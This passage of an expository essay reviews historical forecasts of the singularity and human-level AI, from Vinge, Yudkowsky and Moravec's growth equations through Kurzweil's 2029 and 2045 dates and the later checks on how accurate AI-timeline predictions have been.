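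Vinge based his forecast on an analogy with evolution. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, but humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by imagining what would happen if they tried something. He argued that machines able to run such simulations at much higher speeds would produce a similar jump, and would also create still more intelligent machines in still less time. Sandberg notes that Vinge gave no quantitative model.

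Vinge also distinguished thinking faster from thinking better. He called a human-like mind running at very high speed "weakly superhuman", and doubted that speed alone would bring about the most important changes. He suggested that a thousand years of experience might not give a dog's mind any human insight. The calculations other forecasters added to his idea deal almost entirely with speed.

### Yudkowsky's shrinking doublings

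In November 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, announced an essay called "Staring Into the Singularity" in a mailing-list post headed *Sites* (1996). He started from the observation that computing speed doubled every two years. Human researchers produced these doublings, and their brains did not get any faster. If the researchers were programs running on the computers they designed, each doubling would still take two years of work as they experienced it, but less and less calendar time.

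The first doubling after human equivalence would take two years. The researchers would then be running twice as fast, so the second would take one year, the third six months and the fourth three months. The total is a geometric series:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 / (1 − 1/2) = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. This version assumes the researchers move to faster machines only when a doubling is complete. If they upgrade continuously, their speed s obeys ds/dt = ks², where k is (ln 2)/2, and s becomes infinite after about 2.9 years. This is the growth equation from the first section with r equal to 2.

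Yudkowsky combined computing speeds at the time, their doubling time and an estimate of the brain's processing power, and found that "the numbers match" in 2021. He added that he would like to do it sooner. AI Impacts lists 2021 as his date for the singularity. If he meant the year in which hardware would match the brain, the series predicts infinite computing power in 2025. Computing power did not become infinite by either year, and it has not doubled at anything like the rate in the series.

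Like Solomonoff's equations, the argument leaves out the time it takes to make and test each new generation of chips. Suppose manufacturing adds a fixed three months to each doubling. The first ten doublings then take six and a half years instead of just under four, and no later doubling can take less than three months. Computing power would eventually grow almost sixteenfold a year, but it would never become infinite.

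### Moravec's equations

Moravec wrote a more general version of the idea in February 1999. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec 1999), he assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge, X, multiplies the speed of computers, V:

V = e^X

He was thinking of independent innovations. One discovery might let a program get the same result with half the computation, and another might let engineers fit twice as many components into the same space. Together they would make the computer four times as effective.

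If a constant number of humans add to knowledge at a steady pace, then dX/dt = 1, and V = e^t. This is ordinary exponential growth, as in Moore's law. If computers do all the work, at a rate proportional to their speed, the equation becomes

dX/dt = e^X

Moving X to one side gives e^(−X) dX = dt. Integrating both sides, and setting the clock so that the constant disappears, gives e^(−X) = −t. Time therefore runs from negative values up to zero, with

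X = −ln(−t) and V = −1/t

Both become infinite at t = 0. The speed alone obeys dV/dt = V², so Moravec had arrived at the same exponent as Yudkowsky.

His most realistic version adds back the human researchers, whose contribution is a constant 1, so that dX/dt = 1 + V. The solution is V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1), which follows Moore's law almost exactly until near the end. If the old doubling time was 18 months, the equation gives the following path.

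| Time before the infinity | Computers' contribution | Contribution if Moore's law had continued unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 7.5 years | 0.032 | 0.031 |
| 3 years | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 18 months | 1 | 0.5 |
| 9 months | 2.4 | 0.71 |
| 8 weeks | 14 | 0.93 |

Computers match humans exactly one old doubling time before the infinity. Until a few years before that point, someone who tracked only computer speed would see the usual trend.

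Moravec thought V = e^X was "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect, and searching through a larger store of knowledge may take more computing. He therefore tried weaker assumptions. The infinity remained when speed rose with e to the square root of X, and even when it rose only with the square of X. It disappeared when speed was proportional to X, which gives ordinary exponential growth.

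In October 2003 he looked for the boundary between the two outcomes. The equation in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec 2003) is the growth equation of the first section, with k equal to 1 and r written as (n+1)/n:

dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n), with x = 1 at the start

Its solution is x = (n/(n − t))^n, which becomes infinite at t = n. With an exponent of 2, x becomes infinite at time 1; with 1.1, at time 10; and with 1.01, at time 100. An exponent that close to 1 would be very hard to detect. At time 10, the path with an exponent of 1.01 has grown about 38,000-fold, and the pure exponential about 22,000-fold.

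When Moravec set dx/dt = x(1 + ln x), he got a double exponential, x = e^(e^t − 1), which grows faster than an exponential but is finite at every date. With the logarithm squared, x again reaches infinity at a finite date. In a later discussion with Moravec and Vinge, which Sandberg quotes, Kurzweil said he found it hard to justify an exponent above 1 on theoretical grounds, and preferred the double exponential.

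Moravec did not tie these equations to calendar dates. Vinge's notes for his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005) list Moravec's book *Robot* under "soft takeoff", a transition that lasts for years.

### Whether software would keep up

Moravec argued that AI had disappointed people so far because advances in software follow advances in hardware. From 1960 to 1990, he wrote, computing in general became a hundred thousand times as powerful, but AI programs went on running at about 1 MIPS. Funding for AI fell about as fast as computer prices, and researchers moved from multimillion-dollar machines to $10,000 workstations. Once their computers began to improve in the 1990s, programs began to recognise speech and robots drove across the country.

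Hanson, an economist, replied that these examples were a biased sample because many AI researchers had avoided chess, speech and vision, believing that processing speed limited progress in those fields. They had chosen problems limited by how much a program knew, which faster computers might do little to solve. Moravec answered that the founders of AI had made a "giant mistake" in trying to copy only the conscious surface of thought. He argued that most human intelligence is unconscious and requires enormous processing power as well as a large store of knowledge.

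Hanson also asked why, if speed was the bottleneck, funders should not dismiss most AI researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec replied with an example of 1,000 researchers who each cost $100,000 a year and each had a computer that cost the same. If the computers had 100 MIPS in the first year and the price of computing halved annually, they would reach human-level power in year 20. Dismissing half the researchers to pay for better computers would bring this forward to year 19, and keeping only ten would bring it forward to year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time. He thereby conceded much of Hanson's point, since progress would then depend on the number of experiments and researchers as well as on speed. Hanson asked for an equation that combined these factors, and their published exchange ended there.

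Another commentator, Włodzisław Duch, called speed only one necessary condition. He noted that Japan's fifth-generation computer project had emphasised how many logical inferences its machines would make each second, and that little had come of it. Moravec replied that a mouse's brain is a thousandth the size of a human's, and that AI researchers had been trying to match humans with computers a hundred million times too weak. In his April 2000 essay *Ripples and Puddles*, he granted that missing concepts might seem a plausible obstacle to reasoning, but called the idea "preposterous for sensing". Eyes and ears take in megabytes of data a second, and interpreting even a small part of that means weighing thousands or millions of hypotheses.

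The other forecasters of the period mostly allowed for a delay between human-level hardware and human-level AI. Vinge expected the software to need many false starts, so self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had substantially surpassed the brain. According to AI Impacts, David Waltz predicted in 1988 that human-level hardware would exist in 2017 and that human-level AI might take another twenty years.

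Yudkowsky later rejected the method he had used in 1996. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he argued that the arrival date depends on three factors, including the supply of computing power and progress in understanding cognition and algorithms. Only the supply of computing power can be read from a graph, and he wrote that ignorance of any one factor is enough to invalidate the prediction. This is a strong objection to predicting a precise date, but less so to the weaker claim that AI of a certain kind is unlikely until enough computing power exists.

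If software arrives later than hardware-based timelines predict, the takeoff could also be more sudden. Foresight Institute's *early retirement how soon* raises the possibility that somebody finds the missing ingredient of AI when the hardware to run it is already cheap and plentiful. People could then run many copies at once, or run them very fast, without waiting for better computers.

Developments since then support parts of both positions. IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power by October 2005, but in March 2008 Bostrom reported that there had still been no major breakthrough in general AI, so hardware alone was not enough. Rapid progress later came from training much larger neural networks on much more powerful computers, as Moravec would have expected. The training method, backpropagation, already existed in 1997, but Bostrom had thought it worked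 well only for networks of up to a few thousand neurons and had expected neuroscience to supply something better.

### Which hardware predictions held

The forecast dates for supercomputers were good. Bostrom had expected a machine to reach 10^14 operations a second between 2004 and 2008, and Blue Gene/L performed 2.6 × 10^14 in 2005. The American supercomputer Summit passed his upper figure of 10^17 in 2018, also within the dates he had forecast. Vinge had suggested that if no singularity was coming, hardware progress might begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate enough of the design work. Instead, the speed of the fastest supercomputer doubled about every 13 months between the end of 1997 and October 2005.

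In 1978, Moravec projected that cheap hardware would match the human brain within ten years, which was far too early. He later estimated that a brain required 100 million MIPS and that $1,000 bought only 1 MIPS in 1990.

His 1998 prediction for the 2020s did much better, although the verdict depends on what counts as an operation. Graphics cards that sold for about $1,000 in 2025 can perform more than 10^14 low-precision operations a second, the kind of arithmetic neural networks use. A home computer's general-purpose processor, which is closer to what he meant by MIPS, is still far below that.

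Moravec underestimated how willing people would be to pay for AI computing. David Villa, another commentator in 1998, suggested that a supercomputer for AI would be worth buying, because spending a little more might take machines beyond the human level and let them improve themselves. Moravec replied that it would cost at least hundreds of millions of dollars and that too few people thought it would pay off. AI companies now spend many billions of dollars on computing, and they developed their leading systems in data centres without waiting for a $1,000 machine to match the brain. Moravec also suspected that specialised chips would have only a fleeting advantage over general-purpose ones, but most of those data centres run on chips descended from graphics hardware.

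## Ray Kurzweil's dates of 2029 and 2045

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI by 2029 since his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), and a singularity in 2045 since *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). Like Moravec, he compared the brain's computing power with the computing power a fixed sum of money buys, but he differed from Moravec in thinking that the growth of computing was speeding up.

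Kurzweil began collecting data on technology around 1980 because he wanted his products to suit the world that would exist when he finished them. He explained in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010) that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong.

### The brain and the price of computing

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, estimated the brain's computing power by counting connections between neurons:

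10^11 neurons × 1,000 connections each × 200 calculations a second = 2 × 10^16

This is 200 times Moravec's figure, and Kurzweil called it conservatively high. Four years later he used 10^16 for a simulation that reproduces what each region of the brain does. Simulating the behaviour of every neuron and connection in detail would take about 10^19.

For the price of computing, he plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from the whole of the twentieth century. On a logarithmic scale, steady exponential growth makes a straight line, but his line curved upwards. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by the 1990s. He fitted this formula, in which S is the number of calculations a second that $1,000 buys:

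S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

| Year | Calculations a second for $1,000 | Doubling time at that date |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 0.9 years |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10^24 | 0.7 years |

According to the formula, $1,000 would buy the power of one brain around 2023 and of ten billion brains, roughly the whole human race, around 2049. As with Moravec's forecast, the date depends little on the brain estimate. Moravec's figure of 10^14 gives 2016, and 10^19 gives 2031. Kurzweil also assumed that computers would increasingly run neural-network calculations on cheaper, specialised circuits. He put the saving at a factor of at least 100, equivalent to about six years of progress in 2001.

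Kurzweil's forecast for supercomputers was nearly right. He expected one to match the brain by 2010, and the fastest machine passed 10^16 operations a second in 2011. His forecast for the computing power that $1,000 would buy was too optimistic. His formula gives 5 × 10^16 operations a second for 2025, but graphics cards at about that price performed a few times 10^14 low-precision operations a second that year, or just under 2 × 10^15 at the lowest precision. This put the computing power available for $1,000 four to eight years behind his forecast, depending on which operations are counted.

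### From hardware to human-level AI

Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that hardware was necessary but not sufficient. He thought the most promising way to get the software was to copy the brain's design. Researchers could slice and scan the frozen brain of a dead person, and later send billions of robots the size of blood cells through the capillaries of a living one. He expected such robots to be viable by 2030.

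In his 2005 book, Kurzweil argued that databases of brain scans were doubling in size about once a year and that the ability to model the brain was close behind, according to a summary by AI Impacts. He expected an effective model of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. He predicted that hardware and software together would let a computer pass the Turing test by the end of that decade. In this test, judges hold typed conversations with people and with a machine, and the machine passes if the judges cannot reliably tell which one it is.

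Neuroscientists have not produced such a model. But in the 2001 essay Kurzweil also described a route he considered less compelling, training very large neural networks to understand language. He expected computers to read on their own by the second decade of the century, after which people could have them read all the world's literature. This route is much closer to how the leading AI systems of the 2020s were developed. If human-level AI arrives by 2029, it will probably come from this route.

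Kurzweil's date of 2029 was unusual when he announced it. In remarks collected on the web page *Ray Kurzweil*, he recalled that in 2000 several hundred AI experts attended a Stanford conference on his prediction. By his account, about 80% agreed that machines would reach the human level but thought it would take a hundred years.

### What 2045 measures

Kurzweil did not choose 2045 as the year in which a program starts to rewrite itself. In *The Singularity Is Near* he chose it as the date of "a profound and disruptive transformation in human capability", and he defined that by a quantity of computing. By the mid-2040s, he expected $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations a second. At a spending level of a trillion dollars a year, the new machines built in one year would provide:

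10^26 × (10^12 / 10^3) = 10^35 calculations a second

Ten billion human brains at 10^16 calculations per second each come to 10^26. One year's machines would therefore have a billion times the computing power of the whole human race.

The threshold of a billion is a matter of choice. Kurzweil expected machine computation to overtake that of all living human brains in the early 2030s, but did not count that as the singularity. If spending stays at a trillion dollars a year, his price formula implies that the machines bought in a year would exceed humanity's computation a thousandfold in 2034, a millionfold in 2041 and a billionfold in late 2048. In 2045 the factor would be about 24 million.

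He also expected people to share in this power by connecting their brains to the machines. In words that appear in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he predicted that we would multiply our intelligence a billionfold "by merging with the intelligence we have created". He has since lowered the multiple. In an interview about the 2024 book, reported in PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045*, he put the gain at a millionfold, and in January 2026 he spoke of a thousandfold amplification. He kept the same date, although each new figure would be much easier to reach than the one before.

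Kurzweil's account includes self-improvement. In 2001 he imagined a thousand scientists, each a thousand times as intelligent as the scientists of the time and thinking a thousand times as fast. They would find ways to become more intelligent still, and once they were thinking a million times as fast, they would make a century of progress in an hour. He also thought that a machine that reached human-level intelligence would necessarily far surpass it, because machines can copy what they learn, remember it perfectly and run much faster than neurons. Good and Vinge expected runaway improvement to follow fairly soon, but Kurzweil put the singularity 16 years after human-level AI.

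### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil explains the curve by arguing that people use each generation of technology to build the next. He called this the law of accelerating returns and gave its mathematics in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. The model's three quantities are the computing power that a unit of money buys (V), the world's knowledge of how to build computers (W), and the resources that people devote to computing (N).

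V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂NV

More knowledge gives proportionally better computers, and more computing adds knowledge proportionally faster. If N is constant, the result is ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil assumed that N also grows exponentially, at a steady rate b. Combining the constants into a single number, a, gives:

dW/dt = a e^(bt) W

Dividing both sides by W turns the left side into the growth rate of knowledge, d(ln W)/dt, which equals a e^(bt). Integrating from time 0, when knowledge is W₀, gives:

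ln W − ln W₀ = (a/b)(e^(bt) − 1)

W = W₀ exp((a/b)(e^(bt) − 1))

This is a double exponential. It eventually outpaces any ordinary exponential, but because e^(bt) is finite at every date, so is W.

Sandberg instead gave the solution as proportional to exp(Ct²). This is wrong because its growth rate, 2Ct, rises linearly, while the equation requires a growth rate that rises exponentially. The error probably comes from Kurzweil's 2001 essay, where he wrote the solution as a power raised to another power, with time in both exponents. Those exponents multiply, so the expression contains t² and is not a double exponential. Kurzweil corrected the form in 2005.

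His price formula has exactly the form of the correct solution. Measured from 1900, a is about 0.17 and b about 0.012, so computing power per dollar grew by about 17% a year at first, and that rate rose by 1.2% a year. But in the model, b is also the growth rate of the resources devoted to computing. At 1.2% a year, those resources would have grown only 3.4-fold during the twentieth century. They actually grew from almost nothing to about a trillion dollars a year, by Kurzweil's own figure. The curve may fit the historical prices, but with resources growing that fast, the mechanism he proposed would have made computing power per dollar grow far faster than he observed. This may be because extra spending brings diminishing returns, as in the economists' equation for ideas, where λ can be well below 1.

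### Why he rejected faster growth

Kurzweil knew that slightly different assumptions would send W to infinity, as they had in Moravec's equations. Like Moravec, he thought that innovations tend to multiply one another's effects, so he called his assumption of simple proportionality conservative.

He preferred the double exponential because infinite knowledge was hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, and because this slower curve already fitted the historical data. He also offered a theoretical argument based on networks. If the internet doubles in size, it serves twice as many people, but its value to each of them rises by much less than double. He took that value to be proportional to the logarithm of the number of users, which led him to the equation with a logarithm that Moravec had already solved, and so to another double exponential.

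The argument from finite resources rules out an actual infinity, but it doesn't show that growth must follow the double exponential until physical limits are close. Sandberg found a more serious problem in Kurzweil's assumption that resources, N, grow at a fixed rate regardless of knowledge, W. Better technology should enlarge the economy that pays for computers. If N rises even slightly with W, say as W^0.1, the equation becomes the growth equation of the first section with r equal to 1.1, and W reaches infinity in finite time. Kurzweil wrote in the same appendix that the growing power of technology makes the economy grow exponentially, so on his own assumptions his model should have a finite-time singularity.

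Physical limits would eventually stop the process. In 2001 Kurzweil thought computing would not approach them in this century, but by 2010 he expected it to reach them late in the century.

### Modis on milestones

Kurzweil applied the law to far more than computers. He claimed that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. Smooth doubling every decade gives about 14,800 years. He seems to have applied the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade.

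Part of the evidence was a list of turning points in the history of life and civilisation, such as the first cells, humans and cities. The gaps between them get shorter towards the present. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis had collected turning points from several sources and estimated how much each increased complexity. According to Sandberg, Modis found that an S-shaped curve fitted best, with the present about halfway along, which would mean change is about to slow down. Kurzweil replotted the same data and concluded that the rate of change was doubling every decade.

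Modis replied that the data points were not independent, and he criticised both Kurzweil's method and the general assumption of acceleration. Kurzweil had defended the trend in *The Singularity Is Near* by plotting fifteen lists of milestones by different compilers, which showed similar acceleration. This agreement supports the trend only if the compilers did not share sources or habits of selection. People remember recent events in more detail and are likely to list more of them. If a historian chose one milestone from a billion years ago, one from a hundred million, one from ten million, and so on, each gap would be about a tenth as long as the one before, and history would seem to converge on the present whether the historian lived in 1500 or 2000. The computing data are much stronger evidence, because nobody has to judge which events are important.

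Modis also argued that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential forever. Kurzweil agreed that each technology follows an S-curve. But he said that when one approaches its limit, researchers come under pressure to find a replacement, as they did when vacuum tubes could shrink no further and transistors took over. He counted four such changes before 2001, which makes a fifth plausible but doesn't guarantee it will arrive on time. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to take over. Manufacturers now stack some chips in layers, but still make them from silicon.

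### Allen's complexity brake

In October 2011 the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near*. They accepted that hardware might keep improving, but argued that human-level software would require a deep scientific understanding of the mind. They said such progress gets harder over time because scientists need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories as they learn more about a natural system. Allen and Greaves called this the "complexity brake", and thought that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

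Kurzweil published a reply the same month. He argued that the brain's design cannot be as complicated as Allen and Greaves supposed, because the genome that specifies it contains only about 50 million bytes of information after compression. The brain must therefore repeat the same patterns many times. He also denied that software improves slowly. On one planning problem, computers became about 43 million times as fast between 1988 and 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of only about 1,000, and better algorithms for the remaining 43,000.

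The reply about the genome is not very convincing. A short set of instructions can produce something very hard to understand, and most of what an adult knows comes from experience, not from genes. The neuroscientist David Linden had made a similar objection to Kurzweil's book, arguing that data about the brain may grow exponentially while insight grows only linearly.

Allen and Greaves seem to have been right about neuroscience, since no one had a working model of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. They were wrong to think that AI had to wait for one, because large neural networks made rapid progress without one. The complexity brake could still slow AI research itself. It is the same idea as the β in the economists' equation, and Kurzweil's model has no such term.

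### How his dated predictions scored

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* contained long lists of predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In his first assessment of the 2009 list, Kurzweil judged 89 of 108 predictions entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*. In October 2010 he counted 147 predictions, with 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The entirely and essentially correct predictions make up 86% of that total, a figure that other people often repeat, as Luu noted in *Futurist predictions*.

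He reached this score partly by reading his predictions generously. He had predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and counted music players and cameras as portable computers. He had also predicted that people would commonly wear computers in clothing and jewellery, and cited iPods that people pinned to their shirts. He also counted things he expected within a few years as "essentially correct", because his predictions were for decades, not single years. Some of these did arrive soon. Phone applications that translated speech appeared in late 2009, a few months after he had found none on sale.

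Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, organised an independent check of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and published the results in *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013). He divided the predictions into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. He recruited on Less Wrong, a discussion site, and on a Reddit forum for futurology. According to a companion post with the same title, each volunteer worked through the statements in a different random order, and nine of the 18 who signed up completed some. A separate group rated the statements through a volunteering site called Youtopia. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the check for the 2019 predictions, with 34 assessors and 105 statements.

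| Who assessed | Year predicted | Statements | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2%, with another 12% partly correct |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 65% |

Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself. A score of 42% is better than it sounds, because many of the statements were specific and would have seemed unlikely in 1999, but some were easy. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long journeys and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One assessor marked the first prediction false and the second true, so an unremarkable prediction counted as much as a bold one would have. Many of the predictions also depended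 on one another, so they would tend to succeed or fail together.

The 2019 list did worse despite the longer time allowed. All the assessors agreed that five statements were simply false, and all five were about virtual reality or three-dimensional communication. The highest-rated predictions were that an underclass would still exist and that privacy would remain a major political issue despite strong encryption. Predictions that most teaching and most meetings would be remote were false in 2019 but became temporarily true in 2020, when the pandemic forced people to stay at home.

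Some readers of these results suggested that Kurzweil was right about what would happen but about ten years early. Others thought that everything was taking twice as long as he expected. The same errors in his forecast of human-level AI would move its arrival from 2029 to 2039 or 2059. But one commenter on Armstrong's results observed that Kurzweil tended to exaggerate changes in hardware and biology, and did much better on software such as speech recognition and machine translation. His average score is therefore a poor guide to the 2029 date, which now depends mainly on software.

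### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil made a public bet with Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus. Kapor predicted that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. According to *Bet 1* (2002), the winner's chosen charity receives the $20,000 stake. Kapor chose the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Kurzweil chose his own foundation.

Turing had left many details of his test open, so Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, published a set of rules:

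- A committee of three chooses three judges and three human contestants. Kurzweil and Kapor, or people they appoint, fill two of the committee's places and together choose the third member.
- Each judge exchanges text messages with the computer and each of the three humans for two hours apiece. That makes 24 hours of interviews in all.
- The computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
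- Each judge also ranks the four contestants from least to most human. The computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the humans.

The computer has to meet both conditions before the end of 2029. The human contestants must not have been enhanced by machines or genetic engineering, so that the merger of humans and machines that Kurzweil predicts does not confuse the result. Every contestant, human or computer, may invent a life story.

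These rules are much harder to satisfy than those of a short chatbot contest. In 2014 the organisers of one such contest announced that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reported that Kurzweil tried the program, found it lacking and did not claim victory. He expected a long period of dubious claims before a machine really passed.

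The bet is still open in December 2026. By September 2025, 524 people had forecast the outcome on the forecasting site Metaculus. Together they gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass the test before 2030, according to Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020).

The bet is an imperfect test of Kurzweil's forecast. A machine could be better than people at most mental work and still lose because it answers too quickly or knows too much, unless its developers train it to hide these abilities. Another machine could imitate an ordinary person for two hours without being able to do a scientist's job.

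### His position in 2025 and 2026

Kurzweil has described the 2029 milestone in several ways, so anyone who scores the forecast at the end of 2029 will have to choose which version to use. *Clarification from Ray Kurzweil* (Marcus, 2024) reports that in June 2024 he told the psychologist Gary Marcus he still meant AI that can perform any cognitive task an educated human can. He added that matching the best human poets was a higher standard and might take longer. In January 2026 he described the milestone as AI that has expert knowledge of thousands of fields and can combine insights from all of them. No single human can do that, so this standard is well above passing a Turing test.

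Kurzweil has kept his date of 2029, while some other forecasters now give earlier ones. On a podcast quoted in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, he noted that Elon Musk expected human-level AI in 2026. Kurzweil said many systems would remind people of it by then, but "we really won't be convinced in 2026". He thought people might be convinced in 2027 or 2028. He still cites his 86% record, including in an interview described in TWiT's *Beyond AGI*.

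Kurzweil has also begun working on the technology that his 2045 date requires. In September, Oreskovic (2026) reported in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* that Kurzweil had become an adviser to Subsense, which is developing a brain-computer connection using nanoparticles that people would inhale through the nose, avoiding surgery. In November, in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he defended merging with AI as a continuation of what people have always done, calling it "a way of us expanding who we are", but did not mention a date.

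## The first checks on past forecasts, 2007 to 2016

Armstrong's volunteers scored the predictions of a single forecaster. Forecasts of human-level AI are harder to judge, because nobody can mark one as correct until such AI exists. The first people to try mostly looked for signs of bias in the predicted dates.

### Predictions within a lifetime

In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, gave a talk in Linz called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". Some of her colleagues hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers. She had collected public predictions of when this would become possible and compared each date with the year the predictor would turn seventy. The roboticist Rodney Brooks later wrote that the two matched for every predictor. Maes did not write up the talk or keep her data.

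In 2007, Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, turned Maes's observation into a general law that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the predictor's own lifetime. He published it in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a post on his blog, The Technium. He named the law after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed a similar hope in predictions about other technologies. Kelly charted predictions of the singularity against the predictors' birth dates. About half of the predictors expected it before they died, assuming that they lived to be 100.

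This only weakly supports the law, because the other half expected the singularity after their deaths, even with such a generous lifespan. Also, a 40-year-old who lives to 100 has sixty years left, so many forecasts would fall within that time whatever the person hoped for.

Maes's version is easier to test, because it implies that the predicted dates cluster around the predictor's expected death. When Kaj Sotala, who worked with Armstrong on a large collection of AI predictions, first checked this, only 6 of 37 dates fell within five years of the expected death, according to Armstrong's 2012 post *AI timeline predictions*. In a later count, 12 of 55 did, or 22%. If the dates were spread evenly over the sixty years centred on the expected death, about 17% would fall in that ten-year window, so there was little sign of a cluster.

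AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a different test. If everyone expected AI to arrive when they were 80, a 30-year-old would predict it in fifty years and a 60-year-old in twenty, so age and predicted wait would be strongly negatively correlated. The correlation in the data was −0.017, practically zero. AI Impacts suggested that the law might still hold for mind uploading, because uploading could save a person from death fairly directly, while human-level AI by itself would not.

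### Armstrong and Sotala's collection

The Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), paid Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature for predictions about AI. They collected 257, going back to 1950. Many gave no date, and some were philosophical arguments that AI is impossible. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed the 95 predictions that gave a timeline for AI with mental abilities comparable to a human's.

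Few of these stated a year and a probability, so Armstrong reduced each to a single date by a set of rules:

- If the forecaster gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year.
- If the forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint.
- For a group of experts, he took the date of the median expert.
- If the forecaster dated only partial AI or superintelligence, he used that date without adjusting it.

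The rules left room for judgement. "Within thirty years" could be read as a range with its midpoint fifteen years ahead, or as a deadline thirty years ahead. The last rule also mixed forecasts of different things. Armstrong accepted this because the list had few such forecasts, and about as many were for partial AI as for superintelligence.

The forecast dates varied widely. Gaps of fifty years were common, and seven of the dates were after 2100. Armstrong and Sotala took this as strong evidence that the experts were not forecasting well. They also found that 34 of the 95 forecasts (36%) predicted AI 16 to 25 years after the forecast was made. A common explanation is that forecasters like this range because it is soon enough to make their work seem relevant, but late enough that they will have retired before anyone can prove them wrong. The cluster is consistent with that motive but does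 not prove it.

Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to do badly. Research on expert judgement suggests that experts perform best at repetitive tasks that they can break into parts and that give quick feedback, but people who forecast human-level AI get no feedback for decades. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind", meaning progress through hard work and money, from insight. Managers can estimate roughly how long a video game will take to make, but mathematicians seldom predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis. Forecasts based on the price of computing treat AI as grind, and Armstrong and Sotala thought many of these forecasts failed to show that no new insights were needed.

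### The misread column

Armstrong and Sotala's most damaging finding was that experts' forecasts looked almost the same as non-experts'. Among those they labelled experts, 21 of 62 forecasts gave a date 16 to 25 years away, compared with 13 of 33 for the rest. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh repeated the claim in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014).

*Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) pointed out that Armstrong and Sotala had made a spreadsheet mistake when separating experts from non-experts. The published data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. It did have a column called "expert authority", one of eight that recorded how the person had reached the prediction, and the 62 entries with that label had been treated as expert forecasts. An expert who gave reasons could therefore be counted as a non-expert, while a journalist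 who relied on what experts had told him could be counted as an expert. Kurzweil, Good, Moravec and Brooks each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made the error.

Grace did not have time to sort all the forecasters by expertise again, but AI Impacts had already divided them into four rough groups. One group was researchers working specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. Armstrong redid his chart using these groups.

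| Group | Put AI 10 to 25 years ahead | Put AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different, but the percentages fit a total of just 58 forecasts. Only eight of those were by "others", so a single forecast would change that group's share by about 12 points. Armstrong still saw a tendency to favour 10 to 25 years in every group except "others", though the cluster was less pronounced than before. In the original analysis, 36% of forecasts fell within a ten-year band, and it now took a fifteen-year band to include the same share.

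### The smaller, cleaner dataset

AI Impacts had also edited the data. According to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, its researchers removed duplicates, survey results, repeated forecasts that one person had made within ten years, and entries that were not about general AI. They added a few forecasts that Wang and Potter had missed, and the edited dataset contained 65 forecasts.

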